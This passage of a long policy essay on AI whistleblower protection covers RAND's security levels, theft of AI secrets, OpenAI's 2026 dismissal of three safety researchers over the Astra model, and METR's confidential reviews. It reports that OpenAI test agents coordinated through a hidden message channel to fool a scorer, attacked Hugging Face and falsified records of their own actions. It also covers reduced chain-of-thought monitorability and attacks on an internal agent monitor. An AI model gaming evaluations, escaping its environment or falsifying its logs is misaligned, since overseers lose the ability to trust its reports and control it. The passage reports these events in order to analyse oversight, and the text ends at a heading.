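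A method can be much smaller. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the research organisation RAND by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), draws on 20 experts in AI and security. Some insights consist of a few lines of pseudocode, which an employee can give away in a casual conversation or leave visible on a screen. The experts' example was the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind modern language models. It changed the field, yet someone could have leaked it through an overheard phone call. Other methods, such as a training pipeline with tens of thousands of lines of code, are harder to steal because they are bulky.

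A thief with the computers to run stolen weights can use them at once, but has a copy of only one model. A stolen method can improve every model the thief builds afterward. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that better methods have halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A thief still needs chips, data and engineers to use a method, so the method is worth more to a rival company or a state than to a small criminal group, unless the group can sell it.

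For whistleblower law, this means that an employee is very unlikely to release weights by accident while giving a warning. Someone who publishes two terabytes of parameters has done so deliberately, and a statute can exclude that act in one line. But an honest employee could reveal a method by accident, in a sentence that seems harmless or a screenshot that shows too much. Someone who knows the field well enough to recognise such details therefore has to read the material before it goes out.

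It also limits how much a whistleblower law could add to the risk of losing methods to competitors. Engineers who change jobs take what they remember with them, without needing to pose as whistleblowers. A rival who wants a method that fits in a sentence can already hire someone who knows it, which weakens the objection, raised against the June 2024 letter, that protection invites leaks. The objection is stronger for code and long documents, because a new employer who receives those risks a lawsuit.

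### RAND's security levels

RAND's best-known work on this subject is now mostly useful as history and as a common vocabulary. In that 2024 report, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues asked what it would take to stop different attackers from stealing model weights. They ranked attackers by their resources and defined a security level to match each rank. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-authored the report, counts 38 distinct ways to attack in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*.

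| Level | Whom the defences should stop | Resources of such an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million, or an employee with access |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hackers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
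| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The levels describe defences without rating companies, and the 2026 report does not rate any company either. It adds protections for methods to the same five levels and suggests that most leading developers may already have the measures at the two lowest. *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, is less reassuring. The speaker said that companies do not publish their levels and that weights sometimes still sat on researchers' own laptops. Level 2 for weights, which is meant to stop a lone hacker with $10,000, requires a company to store them only on servers. A company with weights on laptops would fail that requirement.

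In September 2026, independent researchers described to The New York Times bugs that would have exposed OpenAI's code, which suggests that at least one leading company had serious security gaps long after Aschenbrenner's memo. The available evidence is not an audit, but it casts doubt on whether the companies could stop a determined state. The top two levels would require measures such as isolated buildings and travel restrictions, some of which may need government help.

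The potential harm from a theft has also grown. In June 2024 Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told The New York Times that the theft of the company's latest technology would "probably not" be hugely harmful to society. Two years later, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked other organisations. The theft of weights from a model that capable would worry people far more than a theft in 2024 would have.

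Stronger security can both help and hinder people who give warnings. Level 2 in Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' list includes encryption, security training, and a way for staff to report security concerns without fear of reprisal. If Aschenbrenner's account of the formal warning is right, OpenAI failed to meet that last standard in his case. A company that punishes someone for telling the board about a weakness teaches other employees to keep quiet about the next one, which helps attackers.

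The measures at higher levels make whistleblowing harder. Level 4 includes monitoring employees' communications, reviewing what they publish and giving them slightly different versions of a document so that the company can trace a leak to one person. These tools work equally well against a spy and against an employee who sends a document to a regulator. Under compartmentalisation, the report's main principle, each employee sees only the secrets needed for their own work. This limits what a thief can take, but it also leaves fewer people who know enough to notice a danger. A company that moves up the levels therefore needs a reporting channel that its leak investigators cannot search.

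### Who has taken AI secrets, and how

The clearest theft of AI secrets was from Google. Linwei Ding, a software engineer there, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential information from the company's network to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described the chips, networking equipment and software in Google's AI supercomputers. During that period, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began founding another. He promised potential investors an AI supercomputer based on an altered copy of Google's design. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023 and resigned less than two weeks later.

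A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. The Justice Department called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts but let the theft counts stand. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that he did so because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit China's government. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the ruling's description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

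Chhabria sentenced Ding in September to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him, according to Hess's *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (2026).

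Nothing in Ding's case resembles a safety disclosure. He wanted to build a business, and a law that protects people who warn about danger would not have covered him. His case mainly shows how much an ordinary employee could steal, because he was disorganised and still managed to upload files for about a year.

The most recent case may have involved secretly recording conversations. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found an audio recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into a television in an executive conference room. The FBI arrested one of the company's engineers the following week. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the engineer is charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications, and that the complaint does not explain what the engineer wanted to do with any recordings. OpenAI said it had evidence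 of plans to plant more devices, but no sign that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. The engineer had joined the company in 2025, according to *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (Forlini, 2026). No court has yet decided whether the accusation is true.

If it is true, the choice of a meeting room makes sense, because a microphone can capture a method that someone explains aloud, though not weights. RAND's report, published ten weeks before OpenAI found the recorder, lists internal surveillance among six threats specific to methods.

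| Who | What | For whom | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unidentified hacker, 2023 | Details of OpenAI's technology from staff discussions | Unknown; executives believed a private individual acted without a foreign government | Break-in to the internal messaging systems |
| Linwei Ding, Google engineer, 2022–23 | More than 2,000 pages on AI supercomputers | His own Chinese start-up and another Chinese company | Uploads to a personal cloud account |
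| OpenAI engineer, 2026 (charged, not convicted) | Allegedly, conversations about the company's technology | Not stated in the complaint | Recorder in a conference room |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, 2023 (a leak, according to OpenAI) | A document on safety planning | Three outside researchers, for feedback | Shared online from his work account |

AI companies that sue departing employees over trade secrets allege that the employees, like Ding, took material to a new business. But a complaint contains only one side's allegations, and the parties may settle before anyone tests them.

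### Why these cases cannot settle the dispute

Of the four people in the table, only Aschenbrenner was trying to make AI safer, and by his description the document contained no weights and nothing an attacker could use. The people who told reporters about the GPT-4o tests and the 2023 intrusion did not publish such material either. These cases count slightly in favour of broader protection, but they don't show that good-faith disclosures never release anything dangerous.

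There are too few cases for that. If one in four good-faith disclosures released something dangerous, ten in a row would still be harmless about 6 percent of the time, so even a perfect record of ten would leave considerable doubt. Counting also treats all disclosures alike, although a single release of a very capable model's weights could do more harm than a hundred embarrassing stories about test schedules.

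The known cases are not a fair sample either. The public learned of the 2023 intrusion only because two people told a newspaper, and OpenAI might otherwise never have disclosed it. Copying 2,000 pages leaves records that prosecutors can show a jury, but remembering an idea does not, so court cases probably overrepresent bulk copying. A skilled intelligence service may steal a method without the company ever noticing. Harmful disclosures by well-meaning employees could also be missing, because a company that finds a dangerous prompt or an unfixed flaw in a leaked file has good reason not to draw attention to it.

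The known disclosures also come from a period when the law gave employees very little protection. Those who spoke to reporters risked being fired and sued, which probably made them careful about what they handed over. Critics of broad protection predict that employees would be less careful without that risk. Defenders can answer that current law also silences careful employees with something important to report. Cases from before such a law cannot show which effect would be larger.

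## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in 2026

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company accused them of mishandling information, as it had accused Aschenbrenner in 2024. Like him, they replied that they had followed the norms of the time. Their case is harder to judge than his because OpenAI reportedly suspected them of revealing how it had designed a model, and some safety experts considered the design itself dangerous.

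### From the Astra article to the letter from Congress

On 1 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique behind OpenAI's forthcoming model, Astra, improved the model's performance but made it show less of its "thinking". The technique lets a model do part of its reasoning in internal calculations, without writing it out.

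The written part matters for safety because companies check what AI agents are doing partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning steps that a model writes down as it works. In *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn (2026) that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could piece together what had happened in the July attack on Hugging Face. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied to the article that the company cared deeply about this kind of monitoring. He and several colleagues said that OpenAI had limited its use of the technique so that people could still follow Astra's reasoning.

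OpenAI reportedly treated the article as a possible leak and looked for the source. Most public information about the search comes from The Wall Street Journal. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises the newspaper's investigation, security staff summoned the researchers that month and asked them to open their own phones, wanting to read their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, adds that Greenblatt then worked at Redwood Research, a safety organisation, and that OpenAI found the chats used disappearing messages, which Signal deletes after a set time.

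The Wall Street Journal broke the news of the dismissals on 1 October, and Free Press Journal dates the dismissals to the same day. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) repeated the Wall Street Journal's first account, in which the three had allegedly given confidential information to an outside safety organisation.

A week later, on 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI, titled *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They defended their conduct and warned that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. OpenAI replied on 9 October that it had fired the three for a "breach of trust" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", ABC News reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

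On 29 October, Representative Greg Casar of Texas and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman about the dismissals. Casar had already been pressing OpenAI and Anthropic about their security failures. In *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), he complained on 2 September that neither company had been as open as he and dozens of colleagues had asked. In the October letter, the House members asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI could fire them for it. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. They requested answers to 11 sets of questions by 13 November, but OpenAI does not appear to have published any.

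### Three dismissals, three reasons

Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. Balesni had also worked on that investigation and was trying to get AI companies to agree to keep their models monitorable. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. Each researcher says they were given a different reason for their dismissal.

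| Researcher | Reason the researcher reports hearing | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still working out |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply a leak of intellectual property | He never shared any, removed sensitive details from documents and kept his managers informed |
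| Wang | She had accessed an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and its IT staff failed to remove it when she asked |

Wang says the executive's messages appeared in her inbox without any sign of whom they were for. She opened a sensitive one by accident and told the executive within minutes. The other two accounts involve only conversations with outsiders.

OpenAI has given fewer details. It told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). Forlini reported that the company claimed to have found a pattern of misconduct but did not give specific reasons (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging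 Face investigation.

These statements are only loosely consistent. If the mishandling went "beyond" work with an outside evaluator, that work was presumably part of the complaint, which matches what Korbak says he heard. The company may have omitted it when speaking to Forlini because it did not want to seem to punish cooperation with an auditor, or because the other violations mattered more. The three researchers may also have broken different rules, in which case "mishandled sensitive information" would be a fair summary. But the phrase could equally be a cover story, and Balesni calls the dismissals "pretextual".

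The three deny giving The Information its story and say they do not know who did. They had also heard second-hand rumours about a "board-level memo" that someone had shared. They write that OpenAI never raised the memo with them, so they could not respond.

### What nobody has established

The public record does not show whether any of the three shared confidential information or, if one did, whether it was a sketch of Astra's design, a complaint about managers or a meeting date. No one has shown who spoke to The Information, which written policy the three broke, or whether OpenAI would have overlooked the same conduct in someone who had not campaigned for safety. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026) describes them as having fought to keep the workings of AI systems visible and to let outsiders examine them. That effort gives OpenAI a possible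 motive for removing them, but it would also explain why they talked to outsiders so often.

The Signal chats are weak evidence either way. A leaker would use disappearing messages, but many people turn them on for privacy and then forget about them. Once the messages are gone, neither OpenAI nor the researchers can show whether they contained a secret. According to NPR, OpenAI had allowed researchers from METR and from Redwood, Greenblatt's employer, to examine internal records about the Hugging Face breach. Some contact between OpenAI's staff and Redwood's was therefore part of an approved investigation, but it is unclear whether the chats with Greenblatt were related to it.

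### A danger that is also a secret

The argument about Astra would be hard to settle even if everyone knew what the messages contained. An employee can warn that a company rushed a test without revealing how the model works, but warning that a design makes a model harder to monitor may require describing the design, which may be an algorithmic secret.

Suppose an OpenAI employee had wanted to warn outsiders about Astra in August 2026, before any article appeared. The employee could have chosen how specific to make the warning.

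| What the employee could reveal | What a rival would learn | Who could judge the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Astra's written reasoning shows less than that of earlier models | Little, though an expert might guess the cause | Anyone able to read and test the model's reasoning |
| A design choice causes this | That OpenAI gained something it thought worth the loss | Someone able to compare versions with and without the design |
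| The name of the technique | Which approach works well enough for a leading model | Experts, but only for the technique in general |
| How OpenAI built and trained the model with it | Enough to start copying | Experts with access to the company's records |

The least specific warning would have been possible, since the three researchers later published something very close to it. A short description of Korbak's career in their letter mentions that he worked on finding the root cause of a drop in monitorability in "Astra-class models". Readers can learn from this that people can follow these models' reasoning less well than before, but competitors can't learn anything about how to build them.

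However, no one can tell from such a warning what to ask the company to change. Pachocki expected monitoring to become harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". If he is right, OpenAI could abandon the technique and still have the problem. The letter does not name the root cause that Korbak was looking for, so outsiders cannot tell whether the technique in the article was responsible.

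Publishing the name of the technique did not show how much of Astra's reasoning it hid, so critics had to hedge. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that the company seemed to have crossed one of the industry's few red lines, if the report was true. Wildeford called the choice "potentially reckless". Test results would have helped them both more than the name did, and would probably have revealed less to competitors.

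The name itself was not much of a secret. Kahn gives two names for the technique, so other researchers evidently knew the general idea. But competitors could learn from the article that OpenAI had found it useful in one of its best models, which is an idea hazard in Bostrom's sense.

In this case the idea hazard and the safety concern are almost the same. Several experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra's own reasoning than that other companies would copy OpenAI and go further, until nobody could follow what the models were thinking. Competitors are more likely to copy a technique once they know that a leading company relies on it, so a public warning about the practice might help it spread. The three researchers may have had this in mind when they wrote that the article had "undermined our own work on cross-company limits", though they did not explain how.

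Even so, keeping quiet might not have been safer. Competitors might have found out within months anyway by hiring someone from OpenAI, and in the meantime nobody outside the company could have objected. The article let critics respond before OpenAI released the model, and it led the chief scientist to commit publicly to monitoring.

Balesni's work raises a related difficulty. An agreement between companies to avoid unmonitorable designs has to specify which designs count, which is hard to negotiate without discussing designs with competitors. The companies could avoid much of this by agreeing instead that each must show that people can still follow its models' reasoning to a certain standard, however it builds them. This would require a test that everyone trusts, and a company could learn to pass the test without making its models any easier to understand. But this kind of agreement would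 let safety staff discuss the danger without revealing methods.

A 2025 position paper on chain-of-thought monitoring had already asked developers to evaluate how well people can monitor their models and to report the results. Korbak, Balesni and Wang started the paper before they joined OpenAI, and Pachocki was one of its authors. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that under the European Union's code of practice for AI, developers file these results with the AI Office, the EU body that oversees the largest models. So at least one government office could have judged a warning about Astra without the public learning the method. But the company writes its own filing, so an employee who thinks the filing plays down the problem still needs a safe way to tell someone.

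### Enforcing a rule without explaining it

OpenAI has good reasons to enforce its rules on sensitive information. RAND's experts warned that a valuable method may fit into a chat message, and disappearing messages leave nothing to examine afterwards. If a company had to prove what a deleted message contained before it could act, a careful employee could leak secrets without consequences. Espionage is also a threat. On 30 September, a day before the news of the dismissals, OpenAI found the recorder hidden in its conference room. Safety researchers need wide access to do their work, and their accounts would be as useful to a spy as anyone's. Exempting them from the rules because their intentions are usually good would make little sense.

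The company may also be unable to explain the dismissals in public. If it believes someone revealed part of a model's design, describing the offence in detail could confirm the secret to competitors. Employers often say little about dismissals in any case, partly to protect the people concerned and partly because their lawyers expect a lawsuit.

This justifies silence towards the public, but it is a poor reason for keeping the details from the researchers. They already know what they wrote to Greenblatt and METR, so OpenAI could have identified the rule and the message in a private letter to each of them without revealing anything new. Korbak says he received nothing in writing and no details of what he had said or when. Balesni publicly invited the company to write to them with any specific concerns, and predicted it would not.

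The lack of an explanation affects OpenAI's remaining employees. An outside evaluator might ask an engineer there about a gap in the company's monitoring. In August, the engineer would probably have answered. In October, the engineer knows that Korbak lost his job, by his account for the way he talked to METR, but doesn't know which of his messages was the problem. The safest course for the engineer is to say less, or to pass the question to a manager and hope the evaluator gives up. The evaluator then learns less, even if OpenAI didn't intend this.

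Wang described the message to staff as "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next". It is plausible that her former colleagues took it this way, but the evidence comes mainly from the three researchers, who have an interest in the claim and no longer work there. Before the dismissals, many OpenAI employees were willing to criticise the direction of the industry in public. In July, according to Korbak and colleagues, 394 of them signed the petition for tools to slow AI development. But signing a petition does not require sharing internal information, so a similar number of signatures today would not show that employees still feel free to talk to evaluators.

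On 7 October, the day before the researchers' letter appeared, an OpenAI research leader tried to reassure staff in an internal memo, writing that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns. The leader also "strongly" agreed with the researchers' recommendations, one of which was that OpenAI should set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Clear rules would do more for staff than a general assurance, from which an engineer cannot learn where raising a concern ends and mishandling information begins. They would also help OpenAI, which could dismiss a real leaker by citing the specific rule that the person had broken.

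The need for such rules is growing. On 12 September, less than three weeks before the dismissals became public, Altman promised independent evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to retreat from this promise. The company says it stands by it. If it keeps the promise, many more of its employees will talk to outsiders about sensitive matters.

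### Which law might protect them

No existing law clearly covers the three researchers. American employers can usually dismiss people for any reason the law doesn't forbid, so the researchers would have to show that OpenAI fired them for something a statute protects.

Their conversations with outsiders are the weakest basis for such a claim. Nobody has named a law that Astra's design would break, so California's general whistleblower statute probably does not apply. Federal trade secret immunity does not cover messages to a researcher at a private organisation. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act was still a bill.

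Their statements inside the company give them a better chance. Balesni says he discussed monitorability with board members and senior executives, and California's SB 53 protects some safety staff who report serious dangers internally or to the state. He would still have to show that his warnings met the law's conditions and contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI would answer that it objected to his messages to outsiders, which may no longer exist. The outcome could then depend on which side has to prove what those messages contained. Putting that burden on the company would give employees a reason to delete everything, while putting it on the employee could mean that an honest person who used disappearing messages out of habit loses the case.

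The three researchers have not presented themselves as whistleblowers. Their letter does not mention whistleblower law, and they defend their contacts with outsiders as part of their jobs. That may be true, but it is an awkward basis for a claim under statutes that protect people for disclosing something. An employee who says she shared nothing confidential is denying the company's charge, not seeking protection for having shared something because it was dangerous.

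The twenty House Democrats nevertheless called the researchers "apparent whistleblowers" and asked Altman to promise that OpenAI would not fire whistleblowers for sharing safety information. Such a promise might cover conversations with outside experts that the statutes leave out. It would also be voluntary, like the company's 2023 promise to test its models for severe dangers.

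## METR's 2026 reviews: outsiders with confidential access

One of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed had been its contact with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic let METR examine confidential records and publish conclusions about them. Some people argue that reviews like these make public leaks unnecessary, because independent experts can study the confidential material and explain to the public what it means.

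### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks in which an AI agent has to break into software and retrieve data as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they found they could leave each other messages in a shared system for installing software, and they used it to work together on ways to fool the automatic scorer. Many then attacked Hugging Face, an online repository for AI models and datasets, apparently to learn how the scorer worked.

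The public learned about this in stages. OpenAI linked the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, told that company and disclosed the incident publicly the next day. It described the message board at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI learned of the breach only a week after it happened.

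Meanwhile OpenAI had let in three investigators: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR. OpenAI later suspected its employees of passing model designs to Greenblatt.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, describes what the three saw during six days at OpenAI's offices. They received more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, along with about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, but it invited the investigators back twice and gave them a fuller set of data after they questioned how it had put the data together and later noted that the data was incomplete.

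They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and roughly 700 had joined the attack. People had previously believed one or two agents were responsible, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The agents had also researched how to falsify records of their own actions, and about 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small falsifications.

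OpenAI had the right to cut any non-public information from the published review, except the general scope and terms of the work. METR states that, apart from the cuts marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. The most visible limit was on quotations of the agents' reasoning. METR's private report to OpenAI contained over 100 excerpts, but OpenAI allowed only 30 to be published, citing intellectual property. METR paraphrased some of the others.

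An employee could hardly have given the public the same picture safely. Doing so would have meant leaking over a thousand transcripts, many from an unreleased model, and competitors could have studied the reasoning in them.

### What the investigators could not ask

Redwood Research explains that the agreement with OpenAI limited the review to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. Almost all the data came from 7 to 13 July. METR could not examine the agents' use of unauthorised message boards during training, which had been going on since May, or the continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The review also excluded OpenAI's handling of the incident and its planned repairs.

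METR therefore had no mandate to ask whether managers had ignored warnings. The only public information on this came from the leaked emails in which two employees complained to executives about poor monitoring.

METR also revised the review's structure, emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI. Its staff wrote that they had worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting and redaction. They stand by their substantive claims. The admission is unusually candid, but readers cannot tell which sentences would otherwise have been harsher.

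### The pace of research at Anthropic

In its other large review, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how much of the work of building its successors AI was already doing at Anthropic. The danger is that if AI does much of this work, outsiders have less time to examine each model before a stronger one exists.

The company provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, and forecasts for a future model. METR's staff also held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

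Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main evidence they could publish was a score combining many benchmarks, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

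METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) puts the acceleration factor near two. A factor of 1.1 would mean Anthropic had hardly sped up, while 2.9 would mean it had made nearly three years' progress in one. Most of the evidence behind METR's estimate is hidden from readers because, as the report discloses at the top, Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR found most informative. The redactions included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks that might slow research down.

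| | OpenAI review, August 2026 | Anthropic assessment, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What the agents did and why | How much faster research has become, and how much of this is due to AI |
| Effort | Three people, six days on site | The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, over eleven weeks |
| Not examined | Earlier incidents in training; OpenAI's own investigation and repairs | How Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety |
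| What the company cut | Verbatim reasoning beyond 30 excerpts, and some figures | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

### Were the redactions justified?

Anthropic told METR that the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR reported this reason without endorsing it, and wrote, in a passage Brinsa quotes, that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". In its earlier *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerned Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR said that it had not assessed whether Anthropic was right to leave out non-public evidence.

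METR wrote that it had been able to share its highest-level conclusions about risk freely, although Anthropic removed much of the supporting evidence. METR had also secured the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Without that right, readers might have assumed that the benchmark scores were METR's whole case. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) inferred from METR's wording that the hidden case was stronger than the published one.

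Anthropic's reason is plausible, because a rival that knew which methods had produced the gains, or where research tends to get stuck, would know where to focus its own effort. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, made this argument on X and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and nobody can tell the two motives apart by looking at a redacted page.

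A committee of the British House of Commons has tested whether Anthropic will show the material to someone who does not compete with it. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, asked the company for the full report. Pip White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on 4 December, calling the difficulty of verifying METR's work "a trade-off". Byrne (2026), in a reply with the same title, asked the same day for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that reasons for not publishing material do not justify withholding it from a committee.

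Byrne is right about the reason Anthropic gave, since MPs do not build AI models. The company could still answer that MPs might accidentally disclose details, and that parliamentary privilege would protect a member who revealed them in the chamber. Anthropic would find it harder to refuse a body with strict secrecy rules and technical staff. Mowshowitz accepted the redactions as a condition of getting any report, but wanted Congress to subpoena Anthropic.

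### A finding that needed the private version

Through its access, METR also found a gap between what Anthropic knew and what it published. In August 2026 the company had released a risk report that described AI's boost to its research as large but less than twofold. METR read the private version too, where the central estimate was, by Brinsa's account, just under twofold. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed twofold.

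METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Using numbers from the private version of the report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public report's "less than two", which was not plainly false but understated the acceleration.

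This is the best evidence for the view that confidential review can replace leaks. An employee who noticed the discrepancy in August would have had trouble naming a law that it broke, and would have risked a great deal by giving the private report to a journalist. METR made the discrepancy public with the company's consent and without revealing any research methods. But the correction came about three months late, a long delay for information about how fast AI is advancing.

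METR does not seem to have lost access because of its earlier criticism. In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and Anthropic gave METR staff access again in August. That is reassuring, but a company can still change its mind, and METR noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect future access.

### Who controls the review

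In both cases the company chose the reviewer, agreed the scope and made the redactions. It could also narrow the scope later. According to Bot Mutiny, METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between improving capabilities and making models safe, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR could tell the public that the check was dropped but not what it would have found, whereas an employee who knows the figures could simply state them.

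METR takes no payment from the companies it reviews, though it accepts free use of their models, worth about $400,000 in the OpenAI investigation. People also move between evaluators and developers. One member of METR's team for the Anthropic review had declined a job offer from the company, and METR had a colleague without that conflict review this person's work.

Confidential review carries a security risk because an evaluator that holds several companies' secrets is an attractive target. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models and had later probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. But evaluators can also improve security. In October, METR and Redwood reported that they had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents and had found new vulnerabilities. OpenAI said it had already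 fixed the ones that affected production, but METR had not verified this. The order of disclosure matters more than who reports the flaws, since an employee who found them could also warn the company first and the public later.

The White House accord of September 2026 includes a commitment on outside evaluators, but the accord has no legal force. A company that admits an evaluator for two days on one narrow question, or stops inviting those who criticise it, may violate the accord without breaking any law. The federal trade secret immunity might not protect an employee who tells an official that the company is obstructing an evaluator, because the obstruction is not obviously a "suspected violation of law". To change this, a statute would have to give evaluators a right of access and let someone other than the company settle disputes over redactions.

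### Asking an expert without handing over secrets

An employee cannot order a review by METR and may not know whether a worry is justified. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports insiders at AI companies, offers a service called Third Opinion that lets employees ask independent experts a question without handing over confidential material.

Such a service suits worries that people can describe in general terms. An employee who knew about the one-week test of GPT-4o could have asked how long experts would need to test whether a new model can help people build biological weapons. The employee might have dropped the matter if the experts thought a week was plenty, but would have had expert opinion to take to the board or an official if they thought it was far too short.

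It would have helped less with Astra, the OpenAI model whose design made its reasoning harder to follow. An employee who asks whether a particular technique makes a model hard to monitor has to name the technique, and a company searching for a leaker might recognise the question. Unlike METR, which could use OpenAI's transcripts, the experts also cannot check the employee's description. They can say only that a practice would be dangerous if the description is accurate. And asking a question gives the employee no legal protection if the company decides that the wording revealed something confidential.

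It is hard to know how many people have used such services or what resulted, because a service that protects its users cannot easily name them, and a worry that an expert resolves leaves no public record. The evidence that insiders want to discuss safety with outsiders is clearer. Aschenbrenner and Balesni both did so, and both say that OpenAI cited these contacts when it fired them.

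## Two court rulings on revealing lawful conduct: MacLean and Halet

In two cases outside AI, judges had to decide how much an employee could tell outsiders. Robert MacLean, a US air marshal, told a reporter that his agency was withdrawing marshals from flights during a hijacking alert. Raphaël Halet, who worked for an accounting firm in Luxembourg, gave a journalist clients' tax returns. The tax arrangements were legal in Luxembourg, and neither court that heard MacLean's whistleblower defence on appeal found that withdrawing the marshals was illegal. Both men won their cases, for very different reasons.

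### The air marshal's text message

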